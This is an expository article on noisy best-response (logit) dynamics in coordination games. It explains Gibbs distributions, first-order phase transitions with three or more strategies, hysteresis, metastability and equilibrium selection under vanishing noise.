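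A common alternative in economics is the mistakes model, in which a player chooses the best reply with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε, regardless of how much payoff the mistake loses. Suppose four people agree, and each gets 1/4 for every other person who makes the same choice. The first person to switch loses 3/4, but the second loses only 1/4. Under the logit rule at T = 1/4, the odds are about 20 to 1 against the first switch and 2.7 to 1 against the second. In the mistakes model, the odds are the same for both switches, and the long-run distribution no longer follows the potential.

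Blume and Durlauf report that the choice of rule matters less when errors are very rare. In a well-mixed population with two strategies, the favoured state is the same under every rule in which errors that lose the same payoff are equally likely in either direction, including the logit rule and the mistakes model. The result does not extend to players who interact only with neighbours. It also covers only the limit of rare errors, so a critical noise level such as 0.361 is specific to the logit rule and rules with the same ratio of switching probabilities.

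### Players who differ

The proof also assumes that every player has the same noise level T. If each player i has her own noise level T_i, choices depend on differences in u_i/T_i, so these rescaled payoffs must have an exact potential. For two choices, Blume and Durlauf write this as the condition β_i J_ij = β_j J_ji for each pair of players, where β_i = 1/T_i and J_ij measures how much player i gains from matching player j. If all players gain equally from matching one another, a single player with a different noise level violates the condition.

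Different noise levels can also produce detailed balance in a game that lacks it under equal noise. The two people who valued a match at 3 and 1 have no exact potential, and with equal noise they have no Gibbs distribution of this form. If the first person is three times as noisy as the second, 3/T_1 equals 1/T_2 and detailed balance holds, but such a coincidence is unlikely in practice. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, show that without an exact potential the logit rule can fail to favour the states that maximise a weaker kind of potential, even as noise vanishes.

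Whether a Gibbs distribution exists can also depend on small changes in how the payoffs are defined. Blume and Durlauf consider three people in a line, where the middle person has two neighbours and the others have one. If each person's payoff is the average over her neighbours, the middle person cares about each neighbour half as much as that neighbour cares about her, and no Gibbs distribution exists. A Gibbs distribution does exist if the payoff is the sum over neighbours instead. They conclude from such cases that the Gibbs distribution has limited use as an equilibrium concept, but still regard it as important for describing the long-run behaviour of populations that satisfy the conditions.

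Small violations of the conditions don't necessarily change the distribution much. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) proves that when noise is high, the long-run distribution is close to the Gibbs distribution for the part of the game that has a potential, with a relative error of order 1/T². It also cites a bound for games near a potential game, with an error of order δ/T, where δ is the distance between the two games. Both guarantees weaken as noise falls, which is also when the populations in these examples begin to agree.

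### Small steps towards higher payoffs

Firms that set an output level choose from a continuous range, and it may be unrealistic to have them compare every possible level at each revision. Campbell (2005), in *A Gibbsian Approach to Potential Game Theory*, lets players adjust gradually instead. Each player's choice x_i drifts in the direction that raises her payoff, at a speed equal to the slope of the payoff, while normally distributed shocks push it up and down:

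dx_i = (∂V/∂x_i) dt + ν dw_i.

Here dw_i is the random shock and ν its size. The slope of V can replace the slope of the player's own payoff because the game has a potential. For the density f of the population's choices, the drift produces a flow of f∇V, and the shocks produce a flow of −(ν²/2)∇f from crowded regions to empty ones. The two cancel everywhere if ∇ ln f = 2∇V/ν², that is, if

f(x) = exp(2V(x)/ν²)/Z.

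This is the Gibbs distribution with T = ν²/2, and Z is now an integral. The vanishing flow is the continuous form of detailed balance. Campbell also requires choices to bounce back at the ends of their range, so that no probability leaves that range. In *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, Anderson, Goeree and Holt use a similar process and find it stable in all potential games. Campbell instead describes all the players with a single equation and so obtains one explicit distribution for the whole game.

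Campbell also derives the distribution without modelling individual decisions, by considering many copies of the same game whose average potential is fixed. Of all distributions with that average, the Gibbs distribution has the highest entropy, and the average determines T. For the three players, a mean potential of 0.81 implies T = 1/3. In physics, conservation of energy justifies fixing the average, but nothing comparable makes one group of players lose potential whenever another gains it. Szabó and Borsos call the choice of constraints the crucial problem in using the maximum entropy principle outside physics. The derivation is useful for inferring a distribution from limited data, but it explains less about behaviour than the two derivations based on individual choices.

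A Gibbs distribution need not produce a phase transition. Campbell's main example is the Cournot oligopoly, in which many firms choose how much to produce and higher total output lowers the price for all of them. As noise rises, average output moves from its Nash equilibrium level towards the middle of the permitted range without a jump or a kink. When other firms produce more, a firm wants to produce less, which is the opposite of the feedback among users of a file format. Campbell expects a transition to become likely if neighbouring firms compete more strongly with one another than with distant ones.

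### Players who look ahead

All the players so far respond to current payoffs. *Detailed balance and phase transition in Nash equilibria of mean-field Ising game* (Hiura, Koike and Kanazawa, 2026) studies players who plan ahead. In a mean-field game like this one, the population is so large that each player takes its overall behaviour as given, and in equilibrium everybody's best plan reproduces that behaviour. Each player holds one of two opinions, which by default flips at random at rate 1 in each direction. She can change these rates, at a cost that grows with how far her behaviour departs from random flipping, and she benefits from agreeing with the majority. She minimises her expected total future cost, discounted at rate r.

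Let v(s) be the lowest expected future cost for a player who now holds opinion s. The best rate for switching from s to s′ turns out to be exp(−β[v(s′) − v(s)]/2). Dividing it by the rate for the reverse switch gives exp(−β[v(s′) − v(s)]), so detailed balance holds with v in the place of energy:

p(s) = exp(−βv(s))/Z.

The formula resembles Blume's, but it gives the probabilities of one representative player's opinions rather than those of entire configurations. The function v depends on what the other players do, so one has to solve for v and the distribution together. However, the result does not require the game to have an exact potential.

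When β is low, the population divides evenly between the two opinions. Above β_c = 2(r + 2)/J, where r is the rate at which players discount the future and J is the strength of the pressure to conform, the even split becomes unstable and two further equilibria appear, each with a majority for one opinion. The transition is continuous. When r = J = 1, for example, β_c is 6, and at a β one per cent higher the division is about 57 to 43. If players discount the future more heavily, noise must be lower before a majority forms, because the effort of controlling one's opinion comes now and part of the benefit comes later.

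Hiura and colleagues chose relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one random process differs from another, as the control cost because it produces detailed balance. They compare their model with an earlier one that has a quadratic cost. Both models have the same critical value β_c if players flip at the same rate when left alone, since the two costs agree for small amounts of control. Just above β_c, the majority's lead grows in proportion to β − β_c in the earlier model, but in proportion to the square root of β − β_c in theirs, as in the mean-field Ising model.

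## Why do three strategies jump where two change gradually?

In the pure coordination game with q strategies, a player gets 1/N for every other player who uses the same strategy, and nothing for the rest. The file format example is the case q = 3. This game is equivalent to the Potts model with all-to-all coupling. Each pair of matching spins contributes −1/N to the model's energy, so the energy is minus the game's potential. By Blume's theorem, players who revise by the logit rule at noise T therefore spend the same fraction of time in each configuration as the spins do at temperature T.

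### Counting configurations

Suppose n_k of the N players use strategy k, so that x_k = n_k/N. There are N!/(n_1! n_2! … n_q!) ways to assign the players. Stirling's approximation, ln n! ≈ n ln n − n, turns the logarithm of this number into −N Σ_k x_k ln x_k. Each of these configurations has the potential Σ_k n_k(n_k − 1)/2N, which is (N/2) Σ_k x_k² minus a constant of 1/2. In a large population, the free energy per player is therefore

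f(x) = −½ Σ_k x_k² + T Σ_k x_k ln x_k.

At a minimum of f, moving a few players from one strategy to another must leave f unchanged to first order. The quantity ln x_k − x_k/T therefore has the same value for every strategy in use and, as *The mean-field Potts model* (2026) points out, all the shares solve the same equation. As x grows, ln x − x/T rises until x = T and then falls, so it takes any given value at most twice. The shares can thus have at most two different values, one below T and one above. Two strategies cannot both have the larger value, because moving players from one to the other would then lower f, since the gain in potential would outweigh the loss of entropy. At a minimum of f, either all strategies are equally common, or one is more common and the rest are equally common.

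A single number s, the gap between the leading share and each of the others, is then enough to describe the population. The leading share is (1 + (q − 1)s)/q and each other share is (1 − s)/q. The even split has s = 0, and full agreement has s = 1. The condition for a minimum becomes

ln[(1 + (q − 1)s)/(1 − s)] = βs.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds between the leader and a rival. The right side is the difference between their payoffs, which is also s, divided by the noise. The equation holds when players who respond to the current shares by the logit rule reproduce those shares. Economists use the same idea without the physics. *Multinomial Choice with Social Interactions* adds the influence of other people's choices to a logit model and gives conditions under which several self-consistent outcomes exist.

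The even split always solves the equation. For the other solutions, it helps to divide by s and ask what inverse noise a lead of size s requires:

β(s) = (1/s) ln[(1 + (q − 1)s)/(1 − s)].

### Two strategies

For q = 2, the series expansion is β(s) = 2(1 + s²/3 + s⁴/5 + …). It increases steadily from 2 as the lead s grows, so a larger lead always requires less noise. Each β above 2 supports exactly one lead, which shrinks to zero as β falls to 2. The even split stops being a minimum at the same value. The transition at T = 0.5 is therefore continuous, and just below that temperature the lead grows as the square root of the distance from it.

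### Three or more strategies

For larger q, β(s) = q − q(q − 2)s/2 + …, which at first falls from q as the lead s grows. With three strategies, a lead of 0.01 requires β ≈ 2.985, a lead of 0.1 requires 2.88, and a lead of 0.38 requires only 2.746. The required β then rises, reaching 3.70 for a lead of 0.9. A moderate lead can therefore persist at a noise level that would eliminate a small one, because the leader's payoff advantage grows in proportion to its lead, while the log-odds it has to maintain grow more slowly at first.

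As noise falls, uneven states first appear at T ≈ 0.364, where the leading strategy already has a lead of 0.38. The even split remains a minimum of f until T = 1/3, so between these two values of T, f has both even and uneven minima.

The depths can be compared by finding the slope of f along the line of states described by s. Write L(s) for the left side of the condition for a minimum. The slope is then

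f′(s) = T (q − 1)/q × [L(s) − βs],

so the difference in depth between two states is proportional to the area between the curve L(s) and the straight line βs. The curve has a useful symmetry. Replacing s by (q − 2)/(q − 1) − s turns L into 2 ln(q − 1) − L. A half-turn about the point at s = (q − 2)/(2(q − 1)) and height ln(q − 1) therefore maps the curve onto itself. If the straight line passes through this point, the half-turn maps the line onto itself too. The line and the curve then enclose two areas of equal size and opposite sign, so the minimum at s = 0 is exactly as deep as its mirror image at s = (q − 2)/(q − 1). The line passes through the point when

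β_c = 2(q − 1) ln(q − 1)/(q − 2).

At β_c, the even split ties with the q states in which one strategy leads, and Costeniuc and colleagues prove that no other state is lower. The leading share jumps from 1/q to 1 − 1/q, and each other share falls to 1/(q(q − 1)). For q = 3, β_c is 4 ln 2 ≈ 2.773, which gives the critical noise of 0.361 for the file formats.

| Strategies | Critical noise T_c | Leading share at T_c | Noise at which the even split stops being a minimum |
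|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 1/2, without a jump | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.361 | from 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.303 | from 1/4 to 3/4 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.271 | from 1/5 to 4/5 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.202 | from 1/10 to 9/10 | 0.100 |

The jump grows with the number of strategies. With ten formats, the most probable state changes from an equal split to one in which nine people in ten use the same format.

At exactly the critical noise, f has the same value in each of the competing states, so smaller terms in the count determine how much time the population spends near each one. *Energy Landscape and Metastability of Curie-Weiss-Potts Model* (Lee, 2021) gives the next term. Together with the width of each valley, this term implies that a very large population with three formats would spend about 47 per cent of its time near the even split and 53 per cent near the three uneven states, divided equally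 among them.

The shares that the jump skips are still possible. Costeniuc and colleagues also fix the average potential instead of the noise and look for the shares that can arise from the most arrangements of players. For three strategies, the leading share then grows continuously as the potential rises from 1/6. It is 54 per cent at a potential of 0.2 per player, although this state is not the most probable one at any noise level. Nothing in a game keeps the potential fixed, so the version with the jump is the one that applies to players.

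### The cubic term

The usual explanation of the difference between two and three strategies looks at f close to the even split. Integrating the slope term by term gives

f(s) − f(0) = T (q − 1)/q × [(q − β)s²/2 − q(q − 2)s³/6 + q(q² − 3q + 3)s⁴/12 − …].

For q = 2, the cubic term must be zero, because changing s to −s only swaps the names of the two strategies, and f cannot depend on names. With three strategies, a lead of s = 0.25 means shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, whereas s = −0.25 means shares of 1/6, 5/12 and 5/12. Renaming the strategies cannot turn one of these states into the other, so the cubic term need not be zero.

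Suppose β is slightly below q. The squared term is then small but positive, so the even split is still a minimum of f. Without a cubic term, the fourth-power term also raises f, so there is no lower state nearby, and the population stays at the even split until that minimum has flattened out completely. With a cubic term, f rises at first as the population moves away from the even split, then falls below its starting value as the cubic term outweighs the squared one, and finally rises again. f therefore has a lower minimum some distance away while the even split is still a minimum.

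The first three terms of the expansion, shown above, underestimate the size of the jump. For three strategies, they give a transition at T ≈ 0.353 with a leading share of 56 per cent, while the exact values are 0.361 and 67 per cent. They are inaccurate because the jump takes the population well outside the region where a few terms suffice.

### The leader against the rest

There is also an exact explanation that needs no expansion. It follows from a formula in *Thermodynamic versus Topological Phase Transitions* (Blanchard, Gandolfo and colleagues, 2008). The formula separates the free energy into a part that stays the same when the leading share x changes to 1 − x and a part that changes sign. In the game, this amounts to treating the population as two groups, the users of the leading strategy and everybody else.

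The second camp has an advantage and a disadvantage. Its members can spread over q − 1 strategies, which adds ln(q − 1) to the entropy for each of them. On the other hand, because they are spread out, they match one another less often. The net effect is the same as in a game with two strategies in which the leader gets a bonus of

(q − 2)/(2(q − 1)) − T ln(q − 1).

The bonus is negative at high noise and positive at low noise, and it changes sign exactly at T_c. When a bonus changes sign, a population with two strategies jumps if the noise is below a critical value, which for the two camps is q/(4(q − 1)). With three strategies, this critical value is 0.375 and the bonus changes sign at a noise of 0.361, so the population jumps. For every larger q, the bonus also changes sign below the critical value. With two strategies, both terms of the bonus are zero at every noise level, so lowering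 the noise cannot make the bonus change sign.

Lowering the noise in a three-strategy game therefore strengthens the pull towards agreement and shifts the balance from the other strategies to the leading one. The first effect alone would produce a continuous transition.

The argument so far assumes that payoffs rise in proportion to shares. Jahnel, Kuelske and colleagues replace the squares of the shares in the energy with a higher power and prove that the jump persists in the appropriate range of parameters. With a high enough power, even two strategies jump. If the payoff to a format is the fourth power of its share, for example, the leading share jumps from 50 to about 93 per cent near T = 0.29. This happens because the fourth-power term in f is negative at the point where the even split stops being a minimum, and it causes a jump as the cubic term does for three strategies. Such payoffs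 would suit a product that is almost useless until most people have it.

### When the strategies are not equally good

A bonus b for one strategy, paid regardless of what others do, simply adds to the bonus in the two-camp comparison. The jump then occurs where the total is zero, that is, where

b = T ln(q − 1) − (q − 2)/(2(q − 1)).

Blanchard and colleagues show that this straight line in the plane of noise and bonus ends at T = q/(4(q − 1)), where the two minima merge and the leading strategy's share is one half. For three strategies, the line runs from T = 0.361 with no bonus to T = 0.375 with a bonus of about 0.01. With a bonus of 0.005, the favoured strategy's share jumps from 38 to 62 per cent as noise falls past T ≈ 0.368. With any bonus above 0.01, the share rises smoothly as noise falls.

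A bonus of 0.01 is 1 per cent of what a player gets when everybody uses the same format. According to the same free energy, the jump also disappears if matches on one format are worth just over 3 per cent more than matches on the others. The jump with three file formats therefore requires them to be more nearly equal than real formats usually are. With more strategies, the jump persists under larger bonuses, up to about 0.03 for four strategies and 0.17 for ten. With two strategies, any bonus removes the transition.

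These limits apply only to jumps that occur as the noise changes. At low noise, a bonus that passes through zero still causes a jump, as it does with two formats.

A penalty on one strategy has a different effect because it leaves the other q − 1 equally good. Biskup, Chayes and Crawford (2004), in *Mean-field driven first-order phase transitions in systems with long-range interactions*, prove that with four or more strategies the transition stays discontinuous however large the penalty. As the penalty grows, the critical noise rises from its value for q strategies to its value for q − 1. With three strategies, a large penalty effectively leaves two, so the transition must become continuous at some penalty, which is about 0.05 in the free energy used here.

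### Revising in rounds

The minima of f describe players who revise one at a time. Ostilli and Mukhamedov (2013), in *Continuous- and discrete-time Glauber dynamics*, compare them with players who revise in rounds, where a fraction α of the population responds in each round to the shares of the round before. In a large population the shares then follow

x_k(t + 1) = (1 − α) x_k(t) + α exp(βx_k(t)) / Σ_l exp(βx_l(t)).

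For coordination, they find that this makes no difference to where the shares settle. A state that reproduces itself does so for any α, and the stable states are the minima of f under either scheme. Their equation does not determine which of several stable states is the most probable in a finite population, but when everybody revises at once, one can calculate the long-run distribution directly. The difference in log-probability per player between any two stable states is then twice what it is when players revise one at a time. Its sign is unchanged, so the most probable state still jumps at T_c.

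The result is quite different when players want to avoid one another. Suppose commuters choose among q equally good routes and lose 1/N for every other person on the same route. If they revise one at a time, the even split is the only minimum of the free energy, and there is no transition at any noise level. In rounds, too many commuters may leave a crowded route at the same time. If a route has a small excess ε over its equal share, the logit rule gives it a deficit of βε/q among those who revise. The excess in the next round is therefore

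(1 − α)ε − αβε/q.

This is larger than ε and has the opposite sign when β exceeds q(2 − α)/α. The even split is then unstable, and the shares alternate between two values. Equivalently, this happens when the noise T is below α/(q(2 − α)), which equals 1/q when everyone revises in every round. With three routes at T = 0.25, one route's share of commuters can alternate between about 74 and 4 per cent.

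Ostilli and Mukhamedov find that this transition is continuous for any number of strategies, which they had not expected for three or more. The swing starts at zero and grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold. In their expansion, the term that would cause a jump is proportional to q − 2, as in the coordination game, but it is also proportional to the distance from the threshold, so it vanishes at the threshold. This happens because of the alternation. A deviation changes sign twice over two successive rounds, and at the threshold the asymmetric effects of the two rounds cancel.

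They expect such oscillations in many social and economic systems, since people interact at separate moments rather than continuously. The oscillations require a sizeable part of the population to revise their choices at the same moment and on the same information. With three routes, they start only below T ≈ 0.018 if a tenth of the commuters revise in each round, compared with 0.333 if everybody does.

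### When only one state is possible

The population can jump between two states only if the logit rule leaves both unchanged. If there is only one such state at every parameter value in a range, the shares cannot jump in that range. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, May 2026) gives a condition that guarantees a single such state for any payoff matrix. Let λ be the largest factor by which the matrix can magnify a shift of players between strategies when it converts that shift into payoff differences. If βλ is below 2, the logit rule leaves exactly one state unchanged, and the population approaches it from any starting point, whether players revise continuously or all together in rounds.

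In the proof, a shift of size d in the shares changes the relevant payoffs by at most λd. Wang uses the fact that a change in payoffs alters the logit choice probabilities by at most β/2 times its size. If βλ/2 is less than 1, each response is therefore smaller than the shift that caused it, and any two starting states draw closer together. Older proofs of this kind used β rather than β/2, so they needed twice as much noise to guarantee a single state.

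In the pure coordination game, λ is 1 for any number of strategies, so the guarantee holds for T above 0.5. This threshold is exact for two strategies, because a second and a third state appear as soon as T falls below it. For three equally good strategies, the threshold is higher than necessary, since the uneven states appear only at T ≈ 0.364. The sensitivity reaches its bound of β/2 when half the population plays each of two strategies and nobody plays the third, but it is only β/3 when the population is split evenly among all three.

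However, the threshold of 0.5 cannot be lowered for three strategies in general. Wang's condition does not depend on bonuses and penalties, and a heavy enough penalty on one strategy leaves two that split at a noise level arbitrarily close to 0.5.

The condition also applies to games that have no potential and therefore no free energy. Hwang and Rey-Bellet's example with nine payoffs combines a coordination game with rock-paper-scissors. The coordination part alone has λ = 3, and the cyclic part raises λ to √12 ≈ 3.46, so the game has a single self-reproducing state and no jumps above T ≈ 1.73.

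## Why can the jump come late and depend on the starting point?

A large population split evenly among three equally good file formats stays that way when noise first falls below T ≈ 0.361, because the even split is still a local minimum of the free energy f. To reach the deeper minimum, the population would have to drift by chance through shares that are less probable than either minimum, which can take an extremely long time.

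At T ≈ 0.361, two kinds of state are equally probable. At another noise level, called the spinodal, one of them ceases to exist because its minimum in f flattens out. An actual population usually switches at a noise level between these two, which depends on the size of the population and on how fast the noise changes. A state is metastable if it is not the most probable one but a large population still stays in it for a very long time.

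### Lowering the noise and raising it again

The game with three formats has a spinodal on each side of 0.361. Suppose a very large population starts from an even split and the noise slowly falls. The even split survives until T = 1/3, where the smallest deviation grows and the leading format's share jumps from a third to 81 per cent. If the noise then rises, the leading share shrinks gradually to 59 per cent at T ≈ 0.364, where the lopsided minimum disappears and the population falls back to an even split. Between these two noise levels, the shares depend on whether the noise was previously higher or lower, which is called hysteresis.

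The loop is wider with more strategies. With ten formats, as T falls, the even split lasts until T = 0.1, when 99.96 per cent of the population ends up using one format. As T rises again, agreement lasts until T ≈ 0.219.

The behaviour of an evenly split population does not change abruptly at the point where another state becomes more probable. With three formats, a small deviation from the even split shrinks at the rate 1 − 1/(3T), if each player revises once per unit of time on average. At T = 0.361, the deviation shrinks by a factor of e in about 13 revisions per player. At T = 0.34, this takes 51 revisions, and the time grows without limit as T approaches 1/3. An observer could therefore use slow recovery from small disturbances to anticipate the spinodal, but not the equal-probability point.

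### Changing a payoff instead of the noise

With two strategies, two quantities determine whether the population can jump. Let x be the share of strategy 1. The advantage of strategy 1 over strategy 2 is d + K(x − ½), where

K = A11 − A12 − A21 + A22 and d = (A11 + A12 − A21 − A22)/2.

K measures how much a strategy gains from being common, and d is the advantage of strategy 1 when the population is evenly split. Shares reproduce themselves under the logit rule if

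T ln[x/(1 − x)] = d + K(x − ½).

The left side has a slope of T/(x(1 − x)), which is never less than 4T. If K is below 4T, the left side rises faster than the right side everywhere, so they cross only once. Two stable states therefore require

T < K/4 = (A11 − A12 − A21 + A22)/4.

In the pure coordination game, K is 2, which gives the familiar critical noise of 0.5.

In a donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. The four payoffs are b − c, −c, b and 0, so K is zero and the share of cooperators never jumps, whatever b and c are. That share is always 1/(1 + exp(c/T)), which doesn't depend on b. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 has K = −1, so it can't jump either.

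A low enough T is not sufficient, because the payoffs must not favour one strategy too strongly. With u = √(¼ − T/K), there are two stable states only if

|d| < Ku − T ln[(½ + u)/(½ − u)].

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 1 for joint cooperation, 0 for joint defection, 0.8 for a lone defector and −0.5 for a lone cooperator, K is 0.7 and d is −0.15. A state with mostly cooperators exists only when T is below about 0.059, which is lower than K/4 = 0.175. Even then it is metastable, because it and the state with mostly defectors are equally probable only when d = 0.

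Now suppose that matching on format A pays a, matching on format B pays 1, and T = 0.25. The two majorities are equally probable at a = 1, and each consists of 98 per cent of the population. To find the spinodals, we can ask which value of a makes a given share x of A users reproduce itself:

a = (1 − x + T ln[x/(1 − x)])/x.

As x increases from zero, this value rises to 4.28 at x ≈ 0.05, falls to 0.68 at x ≈ 0.82, and then rises again. Both majorities therefore exist for 0.68 < a < 4.28. If nearly everybody starts with B and a slowly rises, a very large population stays with B until A is more than four times as good, then moves almost entirely to A. If a then falls, the population stays with A until a reaches 0.68, where A's share drops from 82 to 2 per cent.

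The range is so lopsided because raising a adds little to the payoff from A when hardly anyone uses it. When 2 per cent of the population uses A, doubling a from 1 to 2 adds only 0.02 to an A user's payoff. A bonus that A users receive regardless of what others do is much more effective. With a = 1, a bonus of 0.27 is enough to remove the B majority. The difference is more extreme at lower noise, and at T = 0.1 the B majority survives until a reaches about 810.

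### How long a population stays where it is

In a finite population, random fluctuations eventually carry the shares over the barrier between two minima. The typical waiting time grows as exp(ND), where N is the number of players and D is the height of the barrier in f divided by T. For three formats at T ≈ 0.361, D is 0.0011, and exp(ND) is about 3 for a thousand players, 80,000 for ten thousand and 10⁴⁹ for a hundred thousand. A thousand players would therefore move between the even split and the lopsided states without much delay, and the loop would hardly be visible. With ten formats, the barrier at the equal-probability point is about 60 times as high, and exp(ND) is 10³¹ for a thousand players.

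Cuff, Ding and colleagues (2012), in *Glauber Dynamics for the Mean-Field Potts Model*, proved how the time to reach the long-run distribution depends on noise when the population starts from the worst possible configuration. Their results cover three or more strategies and the same one-at-a-time revision as the logit rule. Above the upper spinodal, the time is about

ln N / (2(1 − β/q)) revisions per player.

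With three formats at T = 0.4, this time is 21 revisions per player for a thousand players and 41 for a million. The distribution stays far from its long-run form until almost that time, then approaches it abruptly. The total number of revisions across all players grows as N log N above the spinodal, as N^(4/3) at the spinodal, and exponentially in N below it.

The slowdown therefore begins at T ≈ 0.364, although the even split remains the most probable state down to 0.361. Between these two values, relaxation is slow only from starting points that lead the population to get caught in a lopsided state. Cuff and colleagues prove that the formula with ln N holds down to the equal-probability point if one excludes a set of starting configurations whose total probability is exponentially small. In this range, a population that starts from a typical configuration thus avoids the exponentially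 long relaxation time.

*Sharp Mixing Time Asymptotics of Glauber Dynamics for the Curie-Weiss-Potts Model* (Kim and Lee, 2026) determines the exponential time much more precisely. In revisions per player, it is 2π exp(ND) times a constant that does not depend on N, where D is the depth of a lopsided valley divided by T. The result holds at all noise levels below the upper spinodal, except that with three or four strategies it excludes the exact level at which the even split stops being a minimum. For three formats at T = 0.25, D is about 0.26, so a hundred players would need roughly a trillion revisions each.

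The population spends most of that time within a single valley. Kim and Lee prove that it quickly enters a valley, settles into the distribution typical of that valley, and moves to another only much later. Its moves between valleys follow a simple random process with one state per valley. With three formats and T between 1/3 and 0.364, the population has to return to an even split before a different format can take the lead. Below 1/3, it passes through a state in which the old and new leaders are equally common and the third format is rarer. With five or more formats, the direct route from one leader to another becomes easier than the route through the even split while the even split is still a minimum.

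The long-run probabilities in a large population depend only on the deepest minima of f, but the relaxation time depends on all the minima. Samanta, Mukherjee and Zhang (2024), in *Mixing Phases and Metastability for the Glauber Dynamics*, establish this for units with two states that interact in groups of three or more. Relaxation is exponentially slow whenever f has more than one valley. If the population is kept in its valley, relaxation again takes time of order N log N. A metastable population can therefore have steady shares and ordinary fluctuations, as if it had reached equilibrium.

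In the example with payoffs a and 1, the switching point depends strongly on population size. Suppose T = 0.25 and nearly everybody starts with B. When a = 2, a hundred players take tens of thousands of revisions each to move to A, while a thousand players take about 10³⁷ each. If a instead rises slowly over tens of thousands of revisions per player, a hundred players will typically switch when a is near 2, a thousand when it is near 3.5, and a million only shortly before it reaches 4.28. The most probable state changes at or very near a = 1 in all three populations.

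### Temporary changes with lasting effects

Because of hysteresis, a temporary policy can change behaviour permanently. Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, analyse taxes that take a fraction of each player's payoff. Since the logit rule depends only on payoffs divided by T, a tax has the same effect as raising the noise level T. They show that gradually introducing taxes and then gradually removing them can move players from a poor equilibrium to one better for all of them.

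At T = 0.25 and a = 2, a very large population can remain on format B indefinitely. A 23 per cent tax on all payoffs raises the effective noise to 0.325, just above 0.321, the level at which the B majority disappears. The population moves to format A and stays there after the tax ends, with nearly twice its original payoff. In a finite population, the change lasts only as long as the new state does. A is the more probable state here, but a policy that pushed the population into the less probable state would work only until chance reversed it.

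On some of the paths that Wolpert and colleagues study, every small change in the tax rates benefits both players. On others, one player loses at first and might demand compensation, for example from a bond that both players repay later. Their calculations also assume that behaviour adjusts as fast as the taxes change. They warn that a small external disturbance near a spinodal can cause a sudden jump to a worse equilibrium, and that restoring the original conditions doesn't undo the damage. They therefore suggest that a society may want to stay away from spinodals even if doing so lowers total payoff.

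Hysteresis can also benefit one side at the other's expense. In an example from *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017), two players with different noise levels each choose between two options. Matching on the first option gives the first player 10 and the second player 2, while matching on the second gives them 5 and 4. Both players initially choose the second option most of the time. The first player's noise then rises until only one equilibrium remains and returns to its original level, after which both mostly choose the first option. The first player's expected payoff rises from about 4.2 to 7.3, and the second player's falls from about 3.3 to 1.5.

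### Which equilibrium survives vanishing noise?

As noise approaches zero, the condition for two stable states becomes |d| < K/2, which means that everybody playing strategy 1 and everybody playing strategy 2 are both strict Nash equilibria. In the example with two formats, this holds for every positive a. Game theorists use stochastic stability to determine which equilibrium a population will play in the long run. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* credits the concept to Foster and Young. A state is stochastically stable if its long-run probability does not approach zero as noise approaches zero. Under the logit rule in a game with an exact potential, the stochastically stable states are those with the highest potential.

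With two strategies, the state with the higher potential is everybody playing strategy 1 if d is positive, that is, if

A11 − A21 > A22 − A12.

Game theorists then call strategy 1 risk-dominant. Each side of the inequality is the payoff a player loses by switching alone when both players use the same strategy. In the stag hunt above, defection is risk-dominant, but cooperation is payoff-dominant because everybody earns more when all cooperate than when all defect.

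In the format game, the stochastically stable state switches from all B to all A as *a* passes 1. The counterpart in physics is a quantum phase transition, in which the lowest-energy state changes at zero temperature as a parameter such as a magnetic field varies.

The selected state may take too long to appear for anyone to see it. Suppose ten players all use B, A is twice as good, and T is 0.05. At least three of them have to switch against their own interest before A becomes as attractive as B. This takes about 26 trillion revisions per player on average, or about 70 billion years if each player reconsiders once a day. Stochastic stability correctly identifies A as the long-run outcome, but what anyone would observe depends on the starting point.

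The prediction also depends on how errors occur, unless payoffs are proportional to shares. Sandholm's *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability* compares three rules in a stag hunt where hunting hare always has a payoff of 2 and hunting stag has a payoff of sx², with x the share of stag hunters. The logit rule selects stag when s is above 6. In the mistakes model, where all errors are equally likely however much they reduce the payoff, s must be above 8. With normally distributed payoff shocks, which make errors that greatly reduce the payoff especially rare, the threshold is about 5.4.

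Attitudes to risk can also shift the switching point. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026) replace a player's expected payoff with (1/ρ) ln E[exp(ρR)], where R is the random payoff from meeting one opponent. A positive ρ gives more weight to good outcomes, and a negative ρ to bad ones. They prove that risk-seeking players tend to select the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while risk-averse players select the equilibrium whose strategy has the better worst-case payoff. In the stag hunt above, their formula for the mistakes model implies that cooperation replaces defection as the stochastically stable outcome when ρ exceeds about 0.8.

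### Why the order of the limits matters

Predictions about large populations, long times and low noise can conflict because they take these limits in different orders. For example, everybody might start with B in the format game with a = 2 and T = 0.25. If N goes to infinity first, the shares follow a deterministic equation and the population stays near B forever. If time goes to infinity first, any finite population reaches its Gibbs distribution, and a large one then spends nearly all its time near A. Sandholm therefore uses differential equations for what he calls the medium-to-long run, and the stationary distribution for the very long run.

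If the noise is zero from the start, all B is permanent even among ten players, but if the noise is positive while time runs and goes to zero only afterwards, all A is selected.

The order in which we take the limits of large N and small noise often doesn't matter. Sandholm proves that with two strategies and noisy best responses, including the logit rule, the long-run distribution concentrates on the same state in either order.

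When players imitate one another and rarely experiment, the result can depend on which of the two limits is taken first. In Sandholm's example, strategy 1 earns 3 against strategy 0 and 1 against itself, while strategy 0 earns 2 against strategy 1 and 1 against itself. Each strategy does better when it is rare, and the two earn the same when two thirds of the population use strategy 1. A revising player usually copies someone else with a probability proportional to that person's payoff, but with a small probability ε switches regardless of payoffs. If N goes to infinity before ε goes to zero, the population stays near that mixture. If ε goes to zero first, almost all the probability falls on the state in which everybody uses strategy 1, even though a single player who switched to strategy 0 would earn twice as much.

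Chance eventually eliminates strategy 0, after a time that grows exponentially with N. Imitation cannot bring it back, so it returns only through a random switch. With 100 players and ε = 10⁻⁷, this takes so long that the population spends most of its time without strategy 0, whereas with ε = 10⁻⁵ it is usually near the mixture.

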